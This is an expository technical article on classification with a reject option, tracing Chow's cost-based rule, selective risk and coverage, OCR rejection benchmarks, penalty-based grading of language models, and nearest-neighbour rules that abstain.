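# Classification with abstention, from Chow's reject rule to SelectiveNet: stating a cost or setting a target

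## What it means for a classifier to abstain, and how the result is scored

A classifier is a rule that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An ordinary classifier always returns a label, even when it can do little better than guess at random. Classification with abstention also allows it to return no label. Older papers call this a "reject option" and use "rejects" to mean "abstains". Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, likens the choice to that of a general practitioner whose patient has ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can act on a diagnosis that may be wrong, occasionally with catastrophic results, or refer the patient to a specialist, which almost certainly takes time and money.

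The field goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow's approach assigns a fixed cost to every refusal and looks for the rule with the lowest total cost. Other researchers later replaced the fixed cost with a target, either for the error rate on the inputs that get an answer or for the share of inputs that get one. If the data distribution is fully known, both approaches lead to much the same rule. Their guarantees about errors can differ, though, and depend on how the error rate is defined.

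### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose that inputs and their true labels are drawn in pairs from one fixed probability distribution. The posterior probability of a label for an input is the probability that the label is the true one, given that input. If 90% of patients whose X-rays look exactly like a particular X-ray have pneumonia, then "pneumonia" has a posterior probability of 0.9 for that X-ray.

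If every posterior probability is known, the best rule is to pick the most probable label for each input. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and it still makes mistakes. The conditional error of a classifier at an input is the probability that its label for that input is wrong. For the Bayes classifier, this is one minus the largest posterior probability, or 0.1 for the X-ray above. The average of this conditional error over all inputs is the Bayes error. With two labels, where η(x) is the posterior probability of one of them, the Bayes error is the average of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define it as the best error rate any classifier can achieve on a given distribution. Devroye (1988) notes in *Automatic Pattern Recognition* that the error probability of a rule built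 from data cannot fall below the Bayes error either.

An input often doesn't contain enough information to determine its label. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which photographs of pets are labelled with the pets' birthdays. Even millions of photographs would not help, because birthdays are essentially random. Most real cases are less extreme. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out that more training data does not remove errors where two classes overlap, and that the overlap can be seen as a sign of missing features. For example, a blood test might distinguish between two patients whose X-rays look alike.

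The Bayes error therefore depends on the choice of inputs and on how labels are assigned. Ushio and colleagues give an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its makers in effect labelled the photographs at full size and then shrank them, whereas a later project showed people the shrunken versions and collected about 50 votes per image. The Bayes error estimated from those votes is higher than the error rate that a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, achieves on the original labels. The votes reflect the uncertainty of a harder task, labelling the shrunken photographs, so the network has not beaten the Bayes error for the original labels.

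When a classifier abstains on an ambiguous X-ray, it passes the image to someone who may have more information. Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, where the classifier abstains because an input looks unlike anything in its training data, as can happen when a sensor breaks. Chow's rule and its descendants deal with ambiguity. Their theory assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover inputs from a broken sensor.

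### Coverage and two error rates

A classifier that can abstain has two parts. The predictor proposes a label, and the rejector, or selection function, determines whether the classifier outputs it. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) write the pair as (f, g), where f(x) is the proposed label and g(x) is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains. They also allow g(x) to be between 0 and 1, in which case it is the probability that the classifier answers. Many rejectors compute a confidence score, a number used to rank inputs by how likely the proposed label is to be right, and abstain when the score falls below a threshold.

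Coverage, written φ, is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. The reject rate is the rest, 1 − φ. Errors need more care, because there are two natural ways to count them. The joint error rate, E, is the number of wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. Selective risk is the number of wrong answers as a share of answered inputs only. In symbols:

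E = P(the classifier answers and is wrong)

selective risk = P(the answer is wrong, given that the classifier answers) = E / φ

An artificial example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose inputs fall into five equally common groups, in which the best available label has a conditional error of 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 45%, respectively. The designer can have the classifier answer only the easiest group, the easiest two, and so on.

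| Groups answered, by conditional error | Coverage (φ) | Joint error rate (E) | Selective risk (E/φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1%, 4% | 40% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1%, 4%, 10% | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| all five | 100% | 17% | 17% |

With 1,000 inputs, 200 from each group, a classifier that answers everything makes 170 mistakes on average. If it answers only the three easiest groups, it makes 2 + 8 + 20 = 30 mistakes, which is 3% of all the inputs and 5% of the 600 it answered. Either figure could accurately be called "the error rate". Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which researchers use to compare classifiers across thresholds.

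Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, recommend selective risk for a patient who has already received a label from the system and wants to know how often such labels are wrong. The joint error rate, which they call generalized risk, suits someone who doesn't yet know whether the system will answer, such as a hospital manager estimating how many undetected mistakes a year of X-rays will bring. They also prefer it for averaging over many thresholds, because an average of selective risks gives a few confident mistakes a lot of weight. For example, if a system answers only its ten most confident inputs out of 1,000 and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10% but its joint error rate is 0.1%.

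The joint error rate also has a weakness, because it can never rise when a classifier abstains more, however badly the rejector chooses. Suppose a faulty rejector makes the classifier in the example abstain on the easiest group and answer the other four. The joint error rate still falls, from 17% to 16.8%, but selective risk rises from 17% to 21%, which better reflects the rejector's poor choice.

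Published figures need the same care. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. These are shares of all questions, so the error rates of 26% and 75% are joint error rates. Dividing them by coverage gives selective risks of 54% and 76%. Abstaining more often cut the number of wrong answers by about two thirds, but more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong.

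Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a third denominator. It defines the "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Applied to the SimpleQA figures, this definition gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. The "error rate" of gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA is therefore 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the denominator.

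### Stating a cost or setting a target

Low error and high coverage conflict, so a designer has to say how to trade one for the other. There are three common ways to do this. In the stated-cost problem, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and a refusal costs d, and the designer minimises the average cost, E + d(1 − φ). In the target-risk problem, also called "bounded improvement", the designer maximises coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a stated level. In the target-coverage problem, also called "bounded abstention" or "bounded coverage", the designer minimises selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a stated level. The 60% row of the table solves all three problems for suitable values of the cost or the target.

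The main objection to stating a cost is that people often cannot. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, mention cases where errors and refusals are measured in different physical units. A hospital, for example, may not be able to say how many hours of a radiologist's time equal one missed pneumonia. It may find it easier to name an error rate it can accept, or to fix coverage based on how many X-rays its radiologists can read in a day. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the question of which formulation is right "ill-defined" because the answer depends on the application. That seems correct, but the choice still affects what one can say about errors afterwards.

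Researchers sometimes call the two target problems "cost-free" because nobody states a cost. A target still implies a cost for refusals, even when the designer has no number in mind. If refusals had no cost, the best classifier would abstain on every input and never make a mistake. In the five-group example, raising coverage from 40% to 60% adds 200 answers per 1,000 inputs, 20 of them wrong. Raising it again to 80% adds another 200 answers, 50 of them wrong. A designer who stops at 60% acts as if one refusal were between 0.10 and 0.25 times as bad as a mistake.

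### An optimal rule is not yet a guarantee

The table assumes that the designer knows the conditional errors, which designers never know in practice. Chow's analysis also assumes that the distribution of inputs and labels is fully known, and derives the best rule for it. Results of this kind show that no other rule does better by the chosen measure, but the best rule can still be poor. If every input had a conditional error of 45%, the optimal rule for a target coverage of 60% would have a selective risk of 45%.

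Coverage and selective risk are defined in terms of the unknown distribution, so El-Yaniv and Wiener call them "unknown quantities". The designer has only a finite sample of labelled examples and must estimate them by calculating the coverage and selective risk on a particular set of examples, but these estimates can be wrong. The three-group rule in the example has a true selective risk of 5%. Testers who each check 100 answered inputs will find five mistakes on average, but about 12% of them will find two or fewer and might in good faith report a selective risk of 2% or lower.

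A finite-sample guarantee deals with this by making a statement about the true quantities that allows for bad luck in the sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener use the form

Pr{selective risk ≤ B₁ and coverage ≥ B₂} ≥ 1 − δ

where the bounds B₁ and B₂ depend on the sample size, on the set of classifiers under consideration and on δ, a small probability of failure that the designer chooses. The statement must hold for every distribution that the theorem's assumptions allow. With δ = 0.05, if many designers each drew a fresh sample and ran the same procedure, at least 95% of them would end up with a classifier that respects both bounds. The probability refers to the drawing of the sample. It is not the chance that a particular patient gets a wrong label.

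A guarantee about errors can hold even for a poor rule. A classifier that abstains on every input makes no mistakes, and one can guarantee this without looking at any data. A rule that has a guarantee but is far from optimal may therefore leave most inputs unanswered. Without a guarantee, the error level may be unknown even if the rule is optimal. El-Yaniv and Wiener observed in 2010 that most engineering papers on the reject option offered no guarantee about errors.

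A classifier tuned to answer a target share of its training data may answer a quite different share of new inputs. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports an example on CIFAR-10. With a confidence threshold chosen on the training images to answer 75% of inputs, a trained neural network answered 64.16% of the test images. The paper's own system, which learns its rejector and predictor together, had the same target and answered 80.17%. The training and test images were the same kind of photograph, so neither gap comes from a change in the type of input. The gap is worse when a network has enough capacity to fit its training images very closely.

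Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break down the gap between a learned classifier and an ideal one that ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, a classifier that is right 83% of the time, like the one in the five-group example, could answer 83% of inputs without a mistake. Even the Bayes classifier cannot do this, since nobody can tell which member of the 10% group will be the exception. At 60% coverage its selective risk is 5%, while the ideal classifier's is zero, and Rabanser and Papernot call this entire difference Bayes noise. A learned classifier adds further losses, because its family of models may be too limited to approximate the Bayes classifier, or its confidence score may rank hard inputs ahead of easy ones. Estimates from n test examples also carry a random error that shrinks only in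 proportion to 1/√n. The last term in the breakdown covers imperfect training and changes in the data after training.

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a score of 0.8, for example, the label is right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot find that the usual calibration methods do little to close the gap, because they rescale scores without reordering them, and a rejector with a threshold depends on the order. Even a perfectly calibrated score need not equal the posterior probability, as Ushio and colleagues stress. In the five-group example, a score of 0.83 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on it can separate the 1% group from the 45% group.

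## Chow's rule: abstain when the expected cost of answering is higher

In 1957 C. K. Chow was working for Burroughs, an American maker of business machines, on reading the digits and few symbols printed in magnetic ink on bank cheques. A read head converted each character into an electrical signal, and the machine had to identify the character from samples of that signal. Poor printing and electrical noise made the signal for the same character vary, so the character was harder to identify. One possible safeguard was to compare the signal with a template for every character and reject it if the second-best match was too close to the best. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to work out the best safeguard.

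In the abstract of the 1957 paper, Chow names two criteria for the best rule. The main one is the lowest expected cost, given costs that the designer assigns beforehand to each kind of decision. The other is the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, which requires no costs. Most later work took up the version with costs. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, credit Chow's paper with the optimal rule for both, apart from a technical assumption about ties. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted the paper with its 1970 sequel, which covers the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

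### Deriving the rule

In the stated-cost problem, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal d. For an input x, let m(x) be the largest posterior probability of any label. If the classifier answers with the most probable label, its expected cost is the conditional error, 1 − m(x). If it abstains, the cost is d whatever the true label is. The cheaper option is therefore:

answer if 1 − m(x) < d, and otherwise abstain.

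If the two expected costs are equal, either choice is optimal. The average cost over all inputs is the average of these individual costs, and the choice for one input does not restrict the choice for any other. A rule that always picks the option with the lower expected cost therefore minimizes the average cost.

For an X-ray with a conditional error of 0.1, the classifier answers if d = 0.2 and abstains if d = 0.05. With two labels, the rule depends on η(x), the posterior probability of pneumonia. The classifier outputs "pneumonia" when η(x) is above 1 − d and "no pneumonia" when η(x) is below d, and it abstains in between.

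Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that applying the rule requires knowing only which label is most probable and whether its probability exceeds 1 − d, not the full set of posterior probabilities. At d = 0.2, the rule gives the same answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8.

With n labels, the classifier never abstains if d is above 1 − 1/n. The posterior probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/n and the conditional error is at most 1 − 1/n, which means that answering always has the lower expected cost. The limit is 0.5 for two labels and 0.9 for the ten digits. A digit reader with d = 0.7 would abstain on some inputs, but some of its answers would still be more likely to be wrong than right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues, like most researchers, consider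 only costs below 0.5, which rules such answers out.

### Other costs

Real costs rarely come as 0, d and 1. Let a right answer cost W_c, a refusal W_r and a wrong answer W_e. If the conditional error is e, then answering has an expected cost of

(1 − e)W_c + eW_e = W_c + e(W_e − W_c).

This is less than W_r exactly when e is below

d = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

The three costs reduce to a single number, d, as long as a refusal costs more than a right answer and less than a wrong one. Suppose a bank spends 1 cent on each cheque that its machine reads correctly, 6 cents when a clerk takes over and 51 cents when the machine misreads an amount. Then d = (6 − 1)/(51 − 1) = 0.1, and the machine should answer when its conditional error is below 10%.

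In the 1957 paper, Chow also lets the cost of an error depend on which character the machine mistakes for which. He remarks that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. The optimal machine then calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and of rejection, and chooses the option with the lowest.

When mistakes have different costs, the largest posterior probability is not enough to decide when to abstain. Suppose that a missed pneumonia costs 1, a false alarm costs 0.2 and a refusal costs 0.1. If the probability of pneumonia is p, answering "no pneumonia" has an expected cost of p and answering "pneumonia" has an expected cost of 0.2(1 − p). "No pneumonia" costs less than a refusal when p is below 0.1, and "pneumonia" does when p is above 0.5, so the classifier should abstain between 0.1 and 0.5. It answers "pneumonia" at p = 0.6, with a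 40% chance of being wrong, but abstains at p = 0.15, where "no pneumonia" would have only a 15% chance of being wrong. In most of the later literature, every mistake has the same cost, so a single threshold on the conditional error is enough.

### How many errors a refusal prevents

Refusals prevent errors, but they also discard answers that would have been right. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, asked how the two quantities are related when the classifier follows the optimal rule. Let R be the reject rate and E the joint error rate, and suppose the designer lowers the cost of abstaining slightly, from d to d − Δ. The classifier now abstains on some inputs that it used to answer. All of these have a conditional error between d − Δ and d, so about a fraction d of the abandoned answers would have been wrong. If the reject rate rises by a small amount, the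 joint error rate falls by about d times that amount:

dE/dR = −d.

(On the left, dE/dR is the usual notation for a slope. On the right, d is the cost.)

With d = 0.1, the rule's last refusals prevent about one error for every ten inputs refused. The designer accepted that rate by setting the cost of ten refusals equal to the cost of one error. As the reject rate rises, d falls and the curve of E against R flattens. Chow observed that this matched practical experience, in which removing the last few errors generally required rejecting too many inputs. With n labels, the slope is never steeper than −(1 − 1/n), so with two labels the most useful refusals prevent at most one error for every two inputs refused.

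The relation also works in reverse, as a way to calculate the error rate from the reject rates. Let R(s) be the reject rate when the cost of abstaining is s. Raising s from 0 to d brings in answers gradually, starting with the safest. A small increase at s adds inputs whose conditional error is about s, and their share of all inputs is the drop in R. Adding up the errors they contribute gives

E(d) = −∫ s dR(s), with s running from 0 to d.

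The minus sign is there because R falls as s rises. In the five-group example, where the conditional errors are 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 45%, R drops by 0.2 each time s passes one of these values. At d = 0.2 it has passed three of them, so

E = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03,

which agrees with the 3% in the table. The total cost is E + dR = 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.11. Answering one group more would raise it to 0.12 and answering one group fewer to 0.13. Answering everything would cost 0.17, and abstaining on everything 0.2.

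Integrating by parts gives the total cost as the area under R(s) between 0 and d. In the example, R is 1 up to s = 0.01, then 0.8 up to 0.04, 0.6 up to 0.10 and 0.4 up to 0.2. The area is 0.01 + 0.024 + 0.036 + 0.04 = 0.11, as before.

### An error rate without labels

The formula for E(d) contains no true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to use it. One runs the classifier on them, records the largest posterior probability for each and calculates the reject rate at every threshold. Chow thought this valuable because the machine can count its own rejections, but a person has to inspect the characters to find the ones it misread.

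The calculation is accurate only if the posterior probabilities are. Suppose that the classifier in the five-group example is overconfident and estimates every conditional error at half its true value, giving 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. At d = 0.2 it will answer the four easiest groups, and the formula will give a joint error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 8%. Detecting this discrepancy requires labelled examples, however many unlabelled inputs are available. Chow suggested calculating the error-reject curve that the assumed probabilities imply, measuring the real curve on labelled examples, and revising the assumptions if the two disagree.

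This kind of overconfidence also affects decisions, because the classifier answers a group on which it should abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not guaranteed to give the best trade-off when the probabilities are estimated.

### Two overlapping classes

The 1970 paper works through the case of two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions. Suppose that both classes are equally common, that the measurement x has a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the means are −1 and +1. At a given x, the density of the upper class is e^(2x) times that of the lower class. The best label is the class on the same side of zero as x, and its conditional error is

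1 / (1 + e^(2|x|)).

The probability of error is one half at x = 0 and shrinks as x moves away from zero in either direction. With d = 0.1, the classifier answers when e^(2|x|) is greater than 9, that is, when |x| is greater than ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. It abstains when x is between about −1.10 and 1.10.

For the error rates, write c for the half-width of this band and Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. By symmetry it is enough to look at the upper class. The classifier mislabels a member of that class when x falls below −c, and abstains when x falls between −c and c. Hence

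E = Φ(−1 − c) and R = Φ(c − 1) − Φ(−1 − c), with c = ½ ln((1 − d)/d).

| Cost of abstaining (d) | Abstains when \|x\| is below | Reject rate | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (never) | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.47 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 90.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

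Out of 1,000 inputs, a classifier that always answers makes about 159 mistakes. At d = 0.1 it makes about 18, but it also abstains 521 times. Only 141 of those abstentions prevent a mistake, while the other 380 withhold a correct answer. Abstaining is still worthwhile at this value of d, since the average cost is 0.07, compared with 0.159 for always answering and 0.1 for never answering.

The table shows that the curve flattens as the refusal rate rises. Raising the rate from 0 to 20.5% removes about 8 percentage points of error, or 0.4 errors per additional refusal. Raising it from 52.1% to 67.5% removes about 1.1 points, or 0.07 errors per additional refusal.

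In Chow's other example, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 0.5 and 2.5, again with equal frequency. The classes overlap only between 0.5 and 1, where 37.5% of the inputs fall and the best label is wrong one time in three. If d is below 1/3, the classifier abstains on the whole overlap and makes no mistakes. If d is above 1/3, it answers everything and has an error rate of 12.5%. No value of d gives an abstention rate between 0 and 37.5%, so a designer who wanted to refuse exactly 20% of inputs would have to let the classifier abstain at random on part of the overlap. The joint error rate would then be about 5.8%.

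Zero errors are possible here because some measurements can come from only one class. The 1957 paper describes an "error-free" character reader that works on the same principle, answering only when exactly one character could have produced the signal. Normal distributions never reach zero, so any measurement could come from any class, and the only way to rule out errors is to abstain on everything.

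### What the cost limits

Under Chow's rule, every answered input has a conditional error of at most d. Selective risk is the average of these errors, so it is also at most d. This guarantee holds when the posterior probabilities are correct, but selective risk can be well below d. In the table, it is 3.7% when d is 0.1 and 9.7% when d is 0.3.

How far the average falls below the ceiling depends on the inputs. If the two normal classes had means of −2 and +2 instead, they would overlap much less, and the same cost of 0.1 would give a reject rate of 6.8% and a selective risk of 0.6%. If every input had a conditional error of 9%, the classifier would answer all of them and have a selective risk of 9%. A hospital that sets d = 0.1 has stated how it weighs a refusal against a mistake, but it cannot infer its error rate from that number alone.

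Changing the cost does not always change the error rate. In the five-group example, every cost between 0.10 and 0.25 leads to the same three groups. Someone who needs a selective risk of 2% has to find out which cost would produce it, which depends on how the conditional errors are distributed. Similarly, Shekhar and colleagues point out that the best classifier for a fixed reject rate has the same form as Chow's, but its threshold is unknown and has to come from data.

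### Rejection in real character readers

In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well such machines rejected characters. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed results from a conference at which organisations had entered over 40 character-reading systems. The main test consisted of 58,646 handwritten digits. Most entries included a confidence score with each answer, so Geist and Wilkinson could remove the least confident answers step by step and count the remaining errors. Their "error rate" covers only the accepted digits, so it is selective risk.

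The systems used many different methods, but their curves had much the same shape. Up to a reject rate of about 15%, the joint error rate fell roughly exponentially towards a small floor. According to the parameters that Geist and Wilkinson fitted for IBM's system, it got about 3.5% of the digits wrong when it refused none. About 64% of the first digits it refused would have been mistakes. After it had refused 5% of the digits, about 24% of the next digits it refused would have been mistakes, and after 10%, about 9%. If the system's confidence scores had matched true posterior probabilities, these percentages would be the values of d at which Chow's rule would stop refusing at those reject rates.

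Geist and Wilkinson found this pattern in 34 of the 38 systems they compared and called it "inherently inefficient". They judge it against a perfect process, which refuses only digits it would have misread until no errors are left. They accept that even an ideal reader would fall short of this standard if some digits were ambiguous, and they leave open whether the pattern comes from the digits or from weaknesses in the systems.

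A comparison with a human reader is better evidence that the machines could improve. Geist classified the first 10,000 digits by eye, marked 1.22% of them as ambiguous and got 0.35% of the rest wrong. At that reject rate, the best machine made more than four times as many errors among the digits it accepted. The gap is large, although one careful reader on part of one test is a small sample.

One entry also showed how a rejection score can mislead. Most of its refusals caught a mistake, a far higher share than for the other systems. But the system had deliberately given an illegal character to 90% of the digits it refused, which guaranteed that those answers were wrong. Such deliberate errors make the rejector look good while making the classifier worse. They do not reduce the number of errors that remain at a given coverage, which is what matters to a user.

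### Penalties for wrong answers from language models

Recent proposals for grading language models use Chow's arithmetic. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The cost formula then gives d = 1, which is above 1 − 1/n for any number n of possible answers, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Adam Kalai and co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks in OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination and found that nine used this kind of grading.

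The paper proposes that each question should come with an explicit rule: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Let L be the penalty and p the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). Substituting L = t/(1 − t) turns this into p > t. It is Chow's rule with costs of −1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and L for a wrong answer, which give d = 1/(1 + L) = 1 − t. A confidence threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle value, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

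School exams have long used the same device. On a multiple-choice question with five options and a penalty of a quarter of a point, the threshold L/(1 + L) is 0.2. A student who guesses at random has the same chance of being right, so on average guessing neither gains nor loses points. Here d = 0.8, the limit for five labels. With any smaller penalty, students would gain on average by answering every question.

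Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In the SimpleQA results quoted earlier, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points per 100 questions when there is no penalty, but falls behind once the penalty exceeds about 0.04. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The models were tested without a stated penalty and might have abstained more often with one.

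The proposal therefore states the penalty in the question. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies between applications and users, and developers would be unlikely to agree on it. If the instructions state a penalty, the grading is objective even when the number is arbitrary. One model can then score best at every penalty, by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bold one under others.

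Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They stated the rule in the equivalent form of partial credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more often at the higher thresholds, but not often enough. At the two highest, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

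A model that knew its chance of being right and followed the instruction would respect the ceiling in Chow's rule, answering only when its conditional error was below 1 − t. Its selective risk would then also be below 1 − t, so its expected score could not be negative. The negative scores imply that more than 25% of the models' answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.75, and more than 10% at a threshold of 0.9.

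Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy: the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

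Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, and a scoring rule does not supply them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that leads to Chow's rule, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the confidence threshold. It notes that the score provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model can estimate its chance of success. Training a model to respond to the stated threshold has also proved difficult. Wu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but their model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a new training method for the same task, which aims to teach the model to decide for itself whether to answer at the threshold in the prompt.

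## Nearest-neighbour rejection: abstain when the neighbours disagree

Chow's rule requires the posterior probabilities, but in practice a designer has only labelled examples. The designer can estimate the probabilities by assuming a form for the distribution, such as the normal curves in Chow's example, and fitting it to the data. Nearest-neighbour methods make no such assumption. To label a new X-ray, the classifier finds the k labelled X-rays closest to it by some measure of distance and outputs their most common label.

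*The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) introduced a nearest-neighbour rule that can abstain. The (k, k′) rule finds the k nearest examples and predicts a class only if at least k′ of them belong to it. Under the (5, 4) rule, if four of the five nearest patients have pneumonia and one is healthy, the prediction is "pneumonia". If the split is three to two, the rule abstains. With two classes, k′ must be more than half of k so that only one class can reach it.

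### Copying one neighbour

The simplest nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the single nearest example and never abstains. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the number of examples grows without limit, its error rate tends to a value no more than twice the Bayes error.

The reason is that the nearest example approaches the input, until both have practically the same posterior probability η for the first class. The neighbour's label then behaves like an independent second draw from the distribution that produced the input's label. Copying it is a mistake when the two draws differ, which has probability 2η(1 − η). The Bayes classifier errs with probability min(η, 1 − η). The larger of η and 1 − η is at most 1, so 2η(1 − η) is at most twice the Bayes classifier's error probability. If B is the Bayes error over all inputs, the average of 2η(1 − η) is at most 2B(1 − B),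 which is slightly tighter than 2B. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the distribution, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result for all distributions.

In an artificial case, half the inputs have η = 0.95 and the other half have η = 0.6. The Bayes classifier errs on 5% of the first half and 40% of the second, or 22.5% overall. Copying one neighbour's label gives error rates of 9.5% and 48%, or 28.8% overall. The ceiling 2B(1 − B) is 34.9%.

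### Requiring agreement

The same reasoning covers rules that abstain. Under the (2, 2) rule, the classifier abstains when its two neighbours have different labels, which has probability 2η(1 − η). It makes a mistake when both neighbours have one label and the input has the other:

η²(1 − η) + (1 − η)²η = η(1 − η).

This is exactly half the error probability of copying one neighbour. When two neighbours disagree, the nearer one is as likely to be wrong as right, so every two refusals prevent one of the mistakes that copying would have made. (An exercise in Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi's *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* gives 2η(1 − η) as the error of the (2, 2) rule. That is its reject rate. It is also the error rate of a two-neighbour rule that settles disagreements by tossing a coin.)

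The table shows the results of several rules on the artificial case, assuming unlimited examples. The last column gives the lowest selective risk possible at the same coverage. Chow's rule achieves this risk by answering the whole easy half and a random part of the hard half.

| Rule | Coverage | Joint error rate | Selective risk | Selective risk of Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | 100% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 22.5% |
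| (2, 2) | 71% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 15.4% |
| (5, 4) | 70% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| (3, 3) | 57% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.2% |
| (25, 20) | 51% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The (2, 2) rule has a lower selective risk than a Bayes classifier that answers everything, but its answer to any given input is no more accurate. On the hard half, 46% of its answers are wrong, compared with 40% for the Bayes classifier, because two neighbours sometimes agree on the less likely label. Its selective risk is lower because it answers about 90% of the easy half and only 52% of the hard half. Chow's rule separates the two halves more cleanly, since it never refuses an easy input while still answering hard ones.

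### Hellman's bound

Hellman extended the Cover-Hart result to rules that abstain. According to El-Yaniv and Wiener, Hellman showed that the selective risk of these rules, in the limit of unlimited examples, is at most a constant factor times the error of the Bayes rule with a reject option. They believe this was the first bound of its kind for classification with abstention.

For the (2, 2) rule with two classes, Chow's cost argument gives the factor when both rules have the same coverage. Let e be the conditional error of the best label at an input, so that η(1 − η) = e(1 − e). Let E₂ be the joint error rate of the (2, 2) rule, and recall that its reject rate is 2E₂. Now suppose a refusal costs 1/4. No rule can have an average cost below the average of min{e, 1/4}, and e(1 − e) is never larger than either e or 1/4. A competing rule with joint error rate E and the same reject rate therefore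 satisfies

E + ¼ × 2E₂ ≥ E₂, and hence E ≥ E₂/2.

So the (2, 2) rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best rule with the same coverage. Because both rules have the same coverage, the factor of 2 applies to selective risk as well as to the joint error rate.

The ratio is only 1.3 in the table, but it can come close to 2. Suppose the label is a coin toss for 4% of inputs and the rest have a conditional error of 1%. The (2, 2) rule refuses 3.9% of the inputs and gets 1.95% wrong, and only about half of the inputs it refuses are coin tosses. Chow's rule refuses the same number of inputs, all of them coin tosses, and gets 1.0% wrong.

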